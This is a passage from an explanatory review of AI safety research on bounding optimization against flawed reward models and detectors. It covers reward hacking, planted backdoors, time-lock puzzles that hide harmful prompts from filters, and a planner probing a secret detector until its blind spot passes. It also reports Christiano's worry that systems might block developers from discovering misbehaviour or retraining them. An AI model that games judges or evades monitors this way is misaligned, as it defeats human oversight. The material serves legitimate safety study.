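If the planner keeps the better half of its options at each of 20 steps, C is about a million, which is too high for any guarantee when e is one in 100,000. To keep C at 100 over the whole plan, the planner could discard only the worst 21% of its options at each step.

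A quantilizer can reach this limit in the robot's 20-step day, which has ten options at each step. If it keeps the top 10% at each step, it asks for a smile every time, although each choice on its own looks like mild selection. The result is the same day that a score-maximizing planner would produce, and it is 10^20 times more likely than under random choice. A quantilizer that ranks whole days and keeps the top 1% would typically choose a day with six or seven requests for a smile.

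Each separate plan adds to the risk instead of multiplying it. If the robot draws a new plan every day, and each plan independently has a 0.1% chance of an undetected error, the chance of at least one such error in a year is about 31%.

Redrawing plans that the detector rejects can raise C. Suppose the quantilizer draws from the top 1% of plans, the detector rejects 99% of those, and the robot redraws until one passes. Each plan that passes is then 100 times more likely to be chosen than it was without redrawing, so C rises from 100 to 10,000. If the robot instead calls a nurse after the first alarm, C stays at 100.

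### Limits on the average change

Developers cannot easily enforce a cap on every plan's probability when training a neural network, so they usually limit an average instead. They most often limit the KL divergence, which is the average of log(p(a)/p₀(a)) over the plans the search selects.

To see what a limit on KL implies for undetected errors, sort all plans into two groups, those in B and the rest. Grouping cannot increase the KL divergence, so with p for the probability of B after the search,

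p log(p/e) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − e)) ≤ KL

The terms that involve only p are never below −log 2, and the term with 1 − e is never negative. This leaves

p ≤ (KL + log 2) / log(1/e)

With e at one in 100,000, the denominator is 11.5. Even at a KL divergence of zero, where the search changes nothing and p equals e, the formula gives an upper limit of 6%. That gap comes from the simplification, and the inequality above the formula is exact. But the exact inequality is also a weak limit, because a search with a KL divergence of only 0.1 nats can raise the share of undetected errors from 0.001% to about 1.6%.

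The chi-squared divergence penalises large increases much more heavily. It is the average, under the base distribution, of (p(a)/p₀(a) − 1)². A standard inequality, Cauchy–Schwarz, then gives

p ≤ e + √(χ² · e)

Suppose a search raises the rate of undetected errors from 0.001% to 10%, a 10,000-fold increase. The KL divergence can be as low as 0.8 nats, because the natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2 and only a tenth of the selected plans contain these errors. The chi-squared divergence is at least about 1,000.

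A 1% quantilizer has C = 100, a chi-squared divergence of 99 and a KL divergence of 4.6 nats. The next table shows how much an engineer could conclude about undetected errors from only one of these figures.

| Top fraction q | Knowing C | Knowing chi-squared | Knowing KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 0.95% | 26% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 46% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 66% |

Other searches with the same KL divergence as the 1% quantilizer would choose an undetected error 46% of the time, so the KL figures are not just cautious estimates.

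*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives another KL bound, which covers the size of the errors as well as their frequency. If the value model's error always lies within a range of width M, the average error can grow by at most M√(KL/2). For the frequency of undetected errors, this bound is tighter than the formula above only when the KL divergence is very small.

All these limits forbid plans that the base distribution can never produce. This rarely matters for language models because, as Wahi points out, they normally give every allowed text some positive probability. If a text has a base probability of one in a trillion, a model that always writes it has a KL divergence from the base distribution of about 28 nats, but a chi-squared divergence of about a trillion.

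### From correlation to a guaranteed gain

Developers care about undetected errors because they lower true value, and the chi-squared divergence can also bound true value directly. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from the way designers choose a score, which is to picture ordinary behaviour and pick a measure that correlates with what they want. For example, in a traffic simulation where a few self-driving cars help regulate the flow, average speed is a sensible measure because higher speeds go with shorter journeys under ordinary driving.

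Laidlaw and colleagues therefore require only that the score and true value have a positive correlation r under a base policy, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. The score and true value may differ by any amount in situations the base policy rarely or never reaches. The researchers define reward hacking as optimizing the score in a way that leads to a lower true value than the base policy achieves.

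They prove that the score minus a suitable penalty is a lower bound on the improvement in true value. The reasoning is short. Measure the score and the true value in standard deviations under the base policy. The score then equals r times the true value plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the inequality used above, no search can raise the average remainder by more than √((1 − r²)·χ²). If the search raises the average score by G, the true value must therefore rise by at least

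( G − √((1 − r²)·χ²) ) / r

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the penalty's strength as the score's standard deviation times √(1 − r²), so a weaker correlation r requires the search to stay closer to the base policy.

In the care robot's training scenes, smiles and relaxed breathing had a correlation of 0.95. If scores are normally distributed, a 10% quantilizer raises the average score by 1.76 standard deviations with a penalty of 0.94, which guarantees a gain in true value of 0.86. A 1% quantilizer raises the score by 2.67, but the penalty is 3.11, so true value could fall. The guaranteed gain is highest with a quantilizer of around 11%. Even a correlation of 0.95, which most designers would find excellent, therefore justifies only mild selection.

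The second change that Laidlaw and colleagues recommend is to have the penalty compare occupancy measures, which are how often a policy is in each state and takes each action there. Language model training usually compares the probabilities of actions instead. Suppose the care robot starts a 1,000-step day by locking the patient's door, something it did on 1% of days before training. A KL penalty on actions counts only that one unusual choice, for a total of 4.6 nats that day, whereas a penalty on occupancy counts every step the robot takes behind the locked door.

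Laidlaw and colleagues tested these penalties in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and language model training. Penalties on occupancy led to higher true reward in all four, and in some a penalty on actions was hard to tune to prevent reward hacking while still allowing much improvement. The chi-squared version was less sensitive to the chosen penalty strength than the KL version and often did better. But nobody can calculate the occupancy divergence exactly in these environments, so they trained a network to estimate it by telling the two policies' behaviour apart. The proof assumes the exact divergence, so the guarantee no longer holds if the search finds behaviour that this network wrongly classifies as typical.

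Laidlaw and colleagues also mention a mostly theoretical 2024 paper by Huang and others that proposes using the chi-squared divergence to learn from human preferences. Its method resembles direct preference optimization, which trains a language model on preference data without a separate round of reinforcement learning.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximizes the average score minus a penalty proportional to the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the errors are heavy-tailed. For any heavy-tailed distribution of scores, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score and still have an arbitrarily small KL divergence.

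The proof moves a little probability very far out. Choose a high threshold t and raise the chance of a score above t to c/t, for some constant c. These scores are all at least t, so they add at least c to the average, however large t is. The cost is roughly

(c/t) · log(1 / P(score > t))

Under a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than any multiple of t, so the cost shrinks to zero as t grows.

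Suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³, and training raises that probability to 10/t. With t = 1,000, the probability rises from one in a billion to 1%. This adds about 15 to the average score and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the gain is the same but the KL divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require a KL divergence of at least 112 nats.

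This construction changes only a tiny share of answers. If true value has light tails, its average therefore stays close to the base model's while the score rises without limit. A developer who watches the KL divergence would see almost no change. In a nursing home, the robot would behave like an average nurse on nearly all days and do something the value model greatly overrates on the rest.

A limit on C would rule this out, because at t = 1,000 the construction makes the rare errors ten million times likelier. A limit on chi-squared divergence would rule it out too, since the divergence is about 100,000 at t = 1,000 and grows with t. But the chi-squared limit has a similar weakness if the error exceeds t with probability 1/t^1.5. The error's variance is then infinite, and the construction's chi-squared divergence also shrinks to zero as t grows, whereas a limit on C only requires the error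 to have a finite average.

Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed error. If the error is independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises true value without limit. The reason is easiest to see when tails are lighter than exponential. The best policy multiplies each answer's probability by exp(V̂/β). If V̂ is the sum of true value V and error X, this factor splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β), so the search selects for true value as strongly as it would without error. Thomas and Kwa had earlier found a similar division between heavy and light tails for plain selection above a threshold.

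The heavy-tail theorem shows that harmful policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, score and KL divergence are more likely to grow together, which may let true value grow too. They are more worried about a fixed KL budget. A model that already exploits a rare, extreme error can raise its average score by making the error more extreme. To stay within the budget, it can make the error less often or give up quality elsewhere, and giving up quality lowers its score less.

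They also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. They scored 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model with Starling 7B, an open reward model, and found that the scores were roughly normally distributed. The evidence from 30,000 strings of random tokens was mixed. They then used a gradient-guided search to find high-scoring strings. The best one was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add 13.4 nats of KL divergence while raising the average score by only about 0.03. The theorem needs a large increase in score for a small divergence. However, the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10^2,000 possible strings, so it cannot rule out heavy tails.

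Capping the score removes its heavy tails. This is harmless when the cap doesn't change the goal, but a stock-trading agent should account for very large losses, and a cap on its reward would hide them.

But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had seen quality fall under optimization. Kwa and colleagues think this is most likely because errors are not independent of true value, in which case their theorem for light tails would not apply. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why training on flawed reward models works as well as it does.

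### Errors that are already common

A limit on the search protects against rare errors. In Wahi's example, which has five possible outputs, the largest error is on the most common one. He tests a simple stand-in for editing a model's instructions. It multiplies each output's probability by exp(t·f). The number f is fixed for each output, and the optimizer can only choose t, between −2 and 2. The optimizer picks t = −2, which gives the probabilities in the last column.

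| Output | Base probability | True reward | Score | Probability after optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.90 | 92% |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 7.5% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.5% |
| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.04% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.002% |

The average true reward falls from 0.3085 to 0.042, while the average score is 0.870. No output's probability has doubled, and the KL divergence is only about 0.44 nats. This is consistent with the C·e bound, because e is 50%, so a C of 2 allows an error every time. A quantilizer that keeps the top half would always choose output 1.

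With a different score, which overrates the two rarest outputs, the same limited method did well and ended at a true reward of 0.603. Best-of-N peaked at 0.680 under that score, then fell towards 0.1 as N grew. Tightly limiting the search can therefore be the better choice or no help at all, depending on where the score's errors are.

Wahi also shows that a policy farther from the base is not always worse. For example, suppose the base policy is equally likely to choose any of three worthless outputs, and the score overrates only the second, by 1. A policy that chooses the first output 70% of the time and splits the rest equally between the other two has a KL divergence from the base of 0.28 and an average overestimate of 0.15. A policy that instead raises the second output to 40% by choosing only the third less often has a KL divergence of 0.013 and an average overestimate of 0.4.

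Luo and colleagues' simulated robot arms, for example, opened the wrong drawer in one of seven attempts before training, so any C above 7 gives no guarantee about that failure. Similarly, if the nurses whom the care robot imitates often cheer patients up when they should call a doctor, the robot can make that mistake more often without doing anything nurses don't ordinarily do.

A limit on something other than behaviour gives even weaker assurance. Developers who let an AI system rewrite its own instructions may restrict the number or length of the edits, but a one-line instruction can change behaviour a lot. Wahi reports that in one production system, a rewritten prompt raised a language model judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at finding defects did not change.

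### The price of a limit

Armstrong objects that quantilizers have no principled way to set q. If q is too large, the draw includes many mediocre plans, and if it is too small, the top fraction may consist mostly of plans that do serious hidden harm. He also considered choosing among all plans whose score is within a fixed percentage of the best, which lets in fewer mediocre plans but more harmful ones. Neither rule helps if a plan can score high only by doing serious hidden harm.

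Using the bounds to choose q requires measuring e or r. A designer who knows e can set e/q equal to the acceptable risk and solve for q, though someone has to decide what risk is acceptable. A designer who knows r can choose the q with the largest guaranteed gain. But both e and r describe true value under the base distribution, and an estimate from too few cases will miss the rare failures that matter most.

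Even a well-chosen q limits performance, because the C·e bound also caps how often the quantilizer chooses excellent plans. If nurses would think of a particular brilliant treatment once in a million plans, a 1% quantilizer chooses it at most once in 10,000. In the 99% detector example, lowering the guaranteed limit on undetected errors from 1% to 0.1% reduces the average true value from 1.67 to 1.33. A developer under pressure to compete would be tempted to lower q, but halving q doubles the limit on undetected errors.

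Armstrong suggests choosing goals that ordinary plans can meet. If a system with a capped reward and suitable tools is asked to make one paperclip, many safe plans probably score close to the maximum. The care robot's score could similarly stop rising at the level of a good day's nursing. Such goals avoid much of the loss from limiting the search, but only for tasks people already know how to do well.

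### Agents that do not aim at the score

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks much of the problem comes from how designers set up the system's goal. In many designs, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them, and the designers want the actor to find whatever plan the grader scores highest. Turner argues that such an actor is by design looking for inputs that fool the grader, so the designers have to defend the grader against every plan the actor could think of. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that withstands an actor of comparable intelligence.

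He illustrates the alternative with a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. If she could make him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, he would have a reason to look for ways to deceive her. If she instead made him care about working hard, he would still compare plans, perhaps by how good each one feels, but he wouldn't be aiming for a high rating. He would walk away from friends if he expected that talking with them about a video game would distract him in class, and he would reject a plan that merely tricked him into believing he had worked.

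Turner adds that a thoughtful agent would expect the highest-rated of all possible plans to exploit a flaw in its own judgement, so it would avoid an unrestricted search. He also considers maximizing over all plans inefficient, because the system has to spend effort defending its evaluation against its own search.

The main objection in the comments was that the agent must still recognise an error as one. One reader imagined an AI system that values diamonds and finds a cheaper way to make them that adds some impurities. If its concept of diamond is slightly wrong, it may misjudge whether the result still counts as diamond and not notice the mistake. The reader added that the concept could become wrong if a trainer rewarded the system for a realistic picture of diamonds, because the system would then value such pictures and pursue them competently.

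Another reader thought that Turner's distinction only hides the conflict. An action that a programmer regards as exploiting a flaw may be, by the system's own values, a clever way to get more diamonds. On this view, the system's idea of a diamond can differ from the programmer's, just as the grader's can.

Turner replied that an agent that cares about diamonds may stumble on a plan that it overrates, but it wants to avoid such plans, whereas a grader-maximizing actor wants to find them. He conceded that the hard-working child in his example could still make a terrible mistake, such as asking a friend to operate on his brain to improve his concentration. He also argued that values need not be perfect, because a slightly weakened value changes only some decisions, while a grader that badly overrates a single plan can ruin the outcome if the actor searches all plans. His critic agreed that values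 need not be perfect but answered that a value aimed at the wrong thing would still steer the whole search.

Another reader pointed out that people talk themselves into destructive ideologies even though they do not maximize a grader's output. An AI system that thinks as much as a whole society might come across such ideas at least as often. Turner replied that other people usually promote these ideas on purpose, though he agreed that humans sometimes fall for bad ideas.

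Both sides relied on thought experiments, and the C·e bound helps show where they disagree. An agent that considers three plans and picks the best is at most three times as likely to choose any given plan as it is to think of that plan on a single try. If its habits of thought rarely produce undetected errors, the agent is fairly safe, as Turner argues. But training also shaped those habits, and one critic asked how the agent came to think of those three plans. If the nurses' marks taught the care robot to value smiles, asking for a smile may be among the first plans it considers, and it would have no reason to regard the result as a mistake.

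## Can any detection signal survive search of unlimited strength?

A limit on the search keeps undetected errors rare but does not remove them. Without a limit, their rate stops mattering, and the question is whether the planner can reach even one. Let A be the set of all plans the planner could reach, and m the largest overestimate that people would accept. A detector survives search of any strength if

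V̂(a) − V(a) ≤ m  for every plan a in A that raises no alarm

In other words, the detector rejects every reachable plan that the learned value concept overrates. A detector that rejects every plan meets this condition too, so a useful detector must also pass enough good plans.

Let w be the highest-scoring plan that passes. Its true value is at least V̂(w) − m, and no other passed plan a has a higher score. If the value model also never underrates a passed plan by more than m, then

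V(w) ≥ V̂(w) − m ≥ V̂(a) − m ≥ V(a) − 2m

However hard the planner searched, it would end within 2m of the best plan that passes. Engineers could build the detector into the score by giving every rejected plan a very low value, and then safely maximise the new score. A detector that meets the condition would therefore nearly give engineers a value model without exploitable errors, and they added the detector because they could not build such a model.

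### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves a related result for image classifiers. A detector is robust at distance ε on an image x if it labels x correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within distance ε. Tramèr turns such a detector into a classifier that never rejects an image and is robust at distance ε/2.

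The classifier receives a possibly altered image x̂ and runs the detector on it. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier uses the detector's label. If not, it looks for any image x′ within ε/2 of x̂ that the detector accepts, and uses the detector's label for x′. At least one such image exists, because the original x lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Any such x′ is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from x, and at that distance the detector never accepts a wrong label. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

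The reverse also holds. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject every image that has a differently classified image within ε/2, which makes it robust at ε. So the option to reject doubles the distance at which a defence can be robust, but adds little else.

The construction is impractical because searching all nearby images takes far too much computation for a neural network. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data limits the robustness of existing classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. A detector's reported results are therefore suspect if they imply a classifier far more robust than any known one. Of 14 published detectors, 12 had such results. One reportedly handled 75% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly under changes of length up to 2.9, which implies a classifier that is right on 75% under changes up to 1.45. The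 best known classifier managed 30% under changes of that size. Another detector reportedly withstood changes to handwritten digits that were larger than the average distance from one digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Changes that large would let an attacker replace the image. Most of the 14 had faced only fixed attacks that did not target the detector.

The reduction leaves open whether detection is easier to compute than classification, so some proofs that robust classification is computationally hard do not extend to detectors. The reduction also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, does not obey it. Tramèr leaves open whether randomness when the model runs could make it more robust. The care robot's planner does not have to stay near any given plan, so the reduction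 applies to it only loosely. The argument with V̂ and m does not use a distance measure, but it also does not show how much computation a good detector would take.

### Flaws that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have studied whether testing can show that a model has no such flaws. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that hires a dishonest company to train its loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key get whatever answer they want by slightly altering an application.

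One construction uses digital signatures. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, anyone can check the signature, and nobody without the key can forge one. The company adds a check to the classifier that treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. A valid signature changes the decision. Without the key, even someone who can read the classifier's code cannot feasibly find an input that triggers the change.

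The other construction also hides the backdoor's existence. It works for a simple network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company trains the network honestly on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. This gives every input a close neighbour with the opposite label. If certain problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish this network from one without the backdoor, even with all the weights and training data, so no efficient test can certify that a network of this type is free of adversarial examples.

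How much this matters for a planner depends on what it can compute. The care robot's planner has limited time and no key, so if no feasible search can find a valid signature, the planner won't find one either. Goldwasser and colleagues also stress that ordinary adversarial examples differ from planted ones, since anyone can exploit them and they require much larger changes to the input. Their theorems prove that a model can pass every efficient test and still have flaws, but not that ordinary training produces flaws that a planner will find and a test will miss.

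*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) comes closer to flaws that nobody planted. It studies networks whose first layer multiplies the input, a list of n whole numbers, by a fixed random matrix to produce a shorter list of m numbers. There are so many more possible inputs than clearly different outputs that some very different inputs must produce almost the same output. A detector that worked from this output could not tell them apart. A dishonest trainer can choose the matrix in a way that reveals such pairs to them, and if m is much smaller than n, even a test with unlimited computing power can barely distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one. Honestly trained networks of this class also contain such pairs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find them, though an exhaustive search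 would. A detector that relied on the first layer's output would therefore fail against an unlimited search but might withstand any search that people could actually run.

That protection disappears if the planner has much more computing power than the detector. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a 2025 paper on filters for language models, proves that for some models, no filter with less computing power than the model can reliably reject harmful prompts. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which take a known amount of computation to open. If someone puts a harmful request inside such a puzzle, the model can open it but the filter can't. The paper acknowledges that the model in the proof may behave in a contrived way. But a planner that computes for an hour could likewise propose a plan whose consequences a detector can't work out in a second.

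Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more favourable result for triggers that reach a model only through the labels of its training data. Any training procedure that installs such a trigger is also a method for learning it. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and recover the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. A rule too hard to learn cannot be planted this way. Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the rule was easy to learn, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, and when it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance.

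The care robot's flaw also arose from labelled data, but its engineers have no labelled examples of the trigger. Kaneko notes that access to a model's weights does not by itself provide representative examples. If the engineers had enough correctly labelled films of patients who smile on request while in pain, they could retrain the value model and would have less need to detect the flaw.

### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

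Inspecting a model for every possible flaw asks more than a detector has to do, since a detector only judges the plan in front of it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, define this easier task as a game:

1. An attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. Chance picks a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a function f* that differs from f at x* but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
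4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and has to determine which.

With unlimited computing power, the defender can win almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions, a measure of its flexibility. The defender draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, records the given function's outputs and learns a new function from them. A sample this small usually contains none of the altered inputs, so the new function tends to give the original answer at the suspect input. The defender repeats this many times and raises an alarm if most of the new functions disagree with the given one at that input. With d = 1,000, the proof guarantees a win in about 98.5% of games when ε is one in a million and about 85% when ε is one in 100,000. For large neural networks, d can run into the billions, so the guarantee would cover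 only extremely rare triggers.

A defender with limited computing power can still win whenever the class of functions is efficiently learnable. But Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. The attacker can scramble the altered circuit so that the defender can learn nothing useful from its code about where it differs from the original.

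Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, have a much faster defence when all inputs are equally likely. A change that affects very few inputs has to sit at the end of a long series of questions, so the defender only counts the questions asked about the given input. Christiano and colleagues call this defence mechanistic because it examines how the function arrived at its answer. Simple mechanistic defences can fail. In one of their examples, two logical formulas give different outputs on only one input, yet every part of the altered formula receives every combination of signals at least an eighth of the time, so a defender looking for rare signals in the parts would find nothing unusual.

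Christiano and colleagues study triggers as an analogy for an AI system that cooperates during training and stops when it recognises that training is over. They note that the analogy is imperfect, because the attacker in the game must handle a randomly chosen trigger, while a natural flaw need not have a random trigger. They also doubt defences that rely on learning, because similar learning produced the flaw. If the care robot's engineers trained new networks on the value model's own scores, those networks would also count smiles, and the vote would be unanimous. A natural flaw does give the defender one advantage, which is that the developer can observe the whole of training. In the scrambled-circuit proof, a defender who had seen the key used to build the circuit would easily recognise the trigger.

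### Certified detectors

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) presents a detector proven to reject every adversarial example within a set distance, though it also rejects some ordinary inputs.

A guarantee of this kind can follow from a limit on how fast the classifier's scores change. Suppose the difference between any two class scores changes by at most L per unit of distance. If an attacker moves a correctly classified image by at most r and another class then has the highest score, that class can lead the correct one by at most L·r, because it started behind. The detector refuses every image whose top score leads by L·r or less, so it catches every such attack. With L = 2 and r = 0.5, it refuses all images with a lead of up to 1, including images no one has altered.

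Certified results are much weaker than the claims that Tramèr doubted. On CIFAR-10, a certified detector handled 37% of photographs correctly when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255 of its range. The best certified classifier reached 39% when that limit was half as large, which is almost exactly what the reduction predicts.

For text, *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) certifies the decisions of a toxic-prompt classifier. It computes the range of scores a prompt could receive if the numbers representing its words moved by up to a fixed amount, and certifies the decision only if the entire range lies on the correct side of the threshold. Rewording a request may well move those numbers further than the certificate covers.

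Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that works even against backdoors nobody can detect. It adds random noise to the input several times and averages the model's outputs, so that small changes to the input lose their effect. The defender must know roughly how large the attacker's changes can be. An attacker who knows the noise level can make larger changes, and stronger noise makes the model's answers worse.

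Extending such guarantees from a small neighbourhood to every plan requires checking a very large number of plans. Suppose a plan consists of 20 numbers between 0 and 1, and each certificate covers every plan whose numbers are all within 0.1 of the checked plan's. Covering all plans then takes 5^20 certificates, or about 95 trillion, and somebody has to know the true value of each checked plan.

A certificate may also limit something other than missed errors. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tests a detector that keeps updating its record of familiar data. Its certificates limit false alarms and the share of unfamiliar points that enter this record. In the test, an attacker moved each unfamiliar point partway towards its nearest familiar neighbour.

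| Part of the way moved | Average false alarm rate | Unfamiliar points caught |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8% | 61.5% |
| 25% | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| 50% | 4.5% | 4.1% |
| 75% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

The certificates held throughout, but the detector ended up missing almost everything. Some of the moved points may have become harmless as they became familiar, but the detector would also miss a planner that exploits familiar-looking errors.

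### Asking why the score is high

Mechanistic anomaly detection uses a different signal, the reason for a high score. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an alignment theory nonprofit, introduced it in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* with the example of an AI system that predicts what cameras will show in a vault holding a diamond. The cameras may show the diamond because it is still there or because a thief has tampered with them, and the pictures can be identical. In *Heuristic Arguments*, Neyman (2023) mentions a real case in which a robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball learned to hold itself in front of the camera so that it only seemed to be grasping the ball.

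In this method, researchers first find an explanation of why the model predicts a visible diamond on data they trust. They then check whether the same explanation accounts for the model's prediction about a new plan. If the prediction depends on some other mechanism, they raise an alarm, even if the pictures look ordinary.

Whether a detector notices the failure depends heavily on which model it examines. The care robot's value model raises the score for a smile in the same way whether or not the robot asked for it, so examining that model would reveal no anomaly. The difference lies in the model that predicts the effects of the robot's actions. Patients in the nurses' scenes smile because they are comfortable, while the patient in the robot's plan smiles because the robot asked. A detector could notice this if the predictive model represents the two causes separately.

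To make this precise, ARC needs a definition of an explanation. Its candidate is the heuristic argument, which Mark Xu of ARC discussed on AXRP (2023). Such an argument estimates a quantity by treating its parts as independent until someone finds a reason not to. ARC also wants explanations never to assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour. Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates this rule by giving each number below 2^30, about a billion, a value of +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose 520 of 1,000 examined numbers have the value +1. An ordinary sample estimate puts the average over all billion numbers at 40/1,000, or 0.04. A heuristic estimator uses zero for every number it has not examined, which gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004. Not generalising from samples is useful if a model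 might behave well only when people look.

Experiments on mechanistic anomaly detection have used simpler measures. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained detectors on the internal features of language models with deliberate quirks. The detectors worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues think the technique may suit low-stakes uses but needs advances in both detection and evaluation before high-stakes ones. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) proposes influence functions, which estimate how far two examples depend on the same parameters of a model. The method treats an output as anomalous if it shares little of this dependence with a trusted set of examples.

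The theory has advanced less. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, whose writer does not speak for all of ARC, nobody has turned the hope behind the method into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and work on it is "mostly on the back burner". ARC is concentrating on explaining why models perform well. Its best results include an algorithm that, averaged over random weights, estimates the average output of simple networks more efficiently than sampling does. Trained networks contain structure that random ones lack, and according to the post, ARC does not fully understand even one nontrivial example of how to find and use such structure. Analyzing the finished weights would fail on scrambled code like that in the proof about circuits, so ARC plans to record structure as training creates it. The post also says that distinguishing plans that make the world good from plans that make the user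 think so remains a technical problem, and that ARC has spent very little time on it recently.

### Keeping the signal out of the search

Suppose engineers draw a detector at random from a large collection and keep their choice secret, and for any overrated plan fixed in advance, the chance that the detector misses it is at most e. The planner may submit up to k plans and stops at the first one that passes. Every earlier answer is a rejection, so the planner could have listed all k plans beforehand. The chance that an overrated plan from this list passes is at most k·e.

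The bound is much weaker if the planner continues after both passes and alarms and lets every answer steer what it submits next. It has one possible first plan, two possible second plans, four possible third plans, and so on. The detector must now not miss any of

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1

plans, and the bound becomes (2^k − 1)·e. The table shows the results for k = 20 and e = 0.000001.

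| When submissions end | Plans that must not get through | Limit on the chance of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| At the first pass | 20 | 0.002% |
| At the first alarm | 20 | 0.002% |
| At the second alarm | 210 | 0.021% |
| After 20 submissions, whatever the answers | 1,048,575 | None |

A planner can come close to exploiting this fully. Say the detector has a million possible versions, each of which misses exactly one overrated plan, different for each version. If the planner can submit harmless test plans whose answers each halve the number of possible versions, it can identify the secret version after 20 answers. It can then submit the plan that version misses as its 21st, which is certain to pass. The hospital can prevent this by withdrawing the robot at the first alarm and drawing a new detector. It could also draw a new detector for every submission, which brings the bound back to k·e because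 old answers then reveal nothing about the next draw.

Statisticians have the same problem with test data. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork and colleagues (2015) ask how analysts can keep using one hidden test set, or holdout, when earlier results influence what they try next. Their method, the reusable holdout, builds on differential privacy, a set of methods that limit how much an answer reveals about the data behind it. The reusable holdout answers from the training data as long as the training and holdout results roughly agree, so most answers reveal very little about the holdout. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes that scientists form their hypotheses on separate data and use the holdout only to confirm them before publication. Hu and Tang's audit of self-improving systems followed the same principle.

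All these bounds depend on e, which must hold for each overrated plan separately. Engineers can more easily measure an average over typical plans, but that average can differ enormously from the value for a particular plan. If every version of the detector learned from the same films and marks, all of them may pass a requested smile. If they all do, the chance of missing that plan is 100%, whichever version the engineers draw and however well they keep their choice secret. Combining detectors does not help with errors they all share, and Carlini and Wagner's transferred attacks suggest that detectors built in similar ways often share errors.

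### Measuring the outcome afterwards

A later measurement avoids some of this. A nurse who examines the patient the next morning can check whether the patient is in pain, which a detector that works from the film may be unable to do. The planner also cannot test its plans against an examination that has not happened yet.

But the results become part of the optimization once somebody uses them to train the robot or choose the next version. The planner may also influence the measurement, for instance by persuading the patient to tell the nurse that everything is fine. A thief can likewise mislead the vault's owner by tampering with the cameras. To limit this, the nurse would need evidence that the robot cannot control, such as a blood test.

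A later measurement also comes after the harm. Suppose a patient loses one day of comfort for each day a bad routine continues, and each morning's examination has a 99% chance of detecting the routine. The expected loss is 1/0.99, or about 1.01 days. But if the robot tells jokes while the patient needs a doctor for a stroke, even an examination that is certain to detect the error may not restore what the patient has lost. When harm is irreversible, the measurement can only prevent it from happening again.

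In *Returning to ARC*, Paul Christiano, who became ARC's executive director again in 2026, describes a worse possibility. Developers who discover misbehaviour will try to regain control of the system and retrain it, so a system that has learned to avoid penalties would have an incentive to stop them from discovering the misbehaviour or regaining control. He thinks that very powerful and widely deployed systems could probably do so permanently.

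### How much researchers expect from detection

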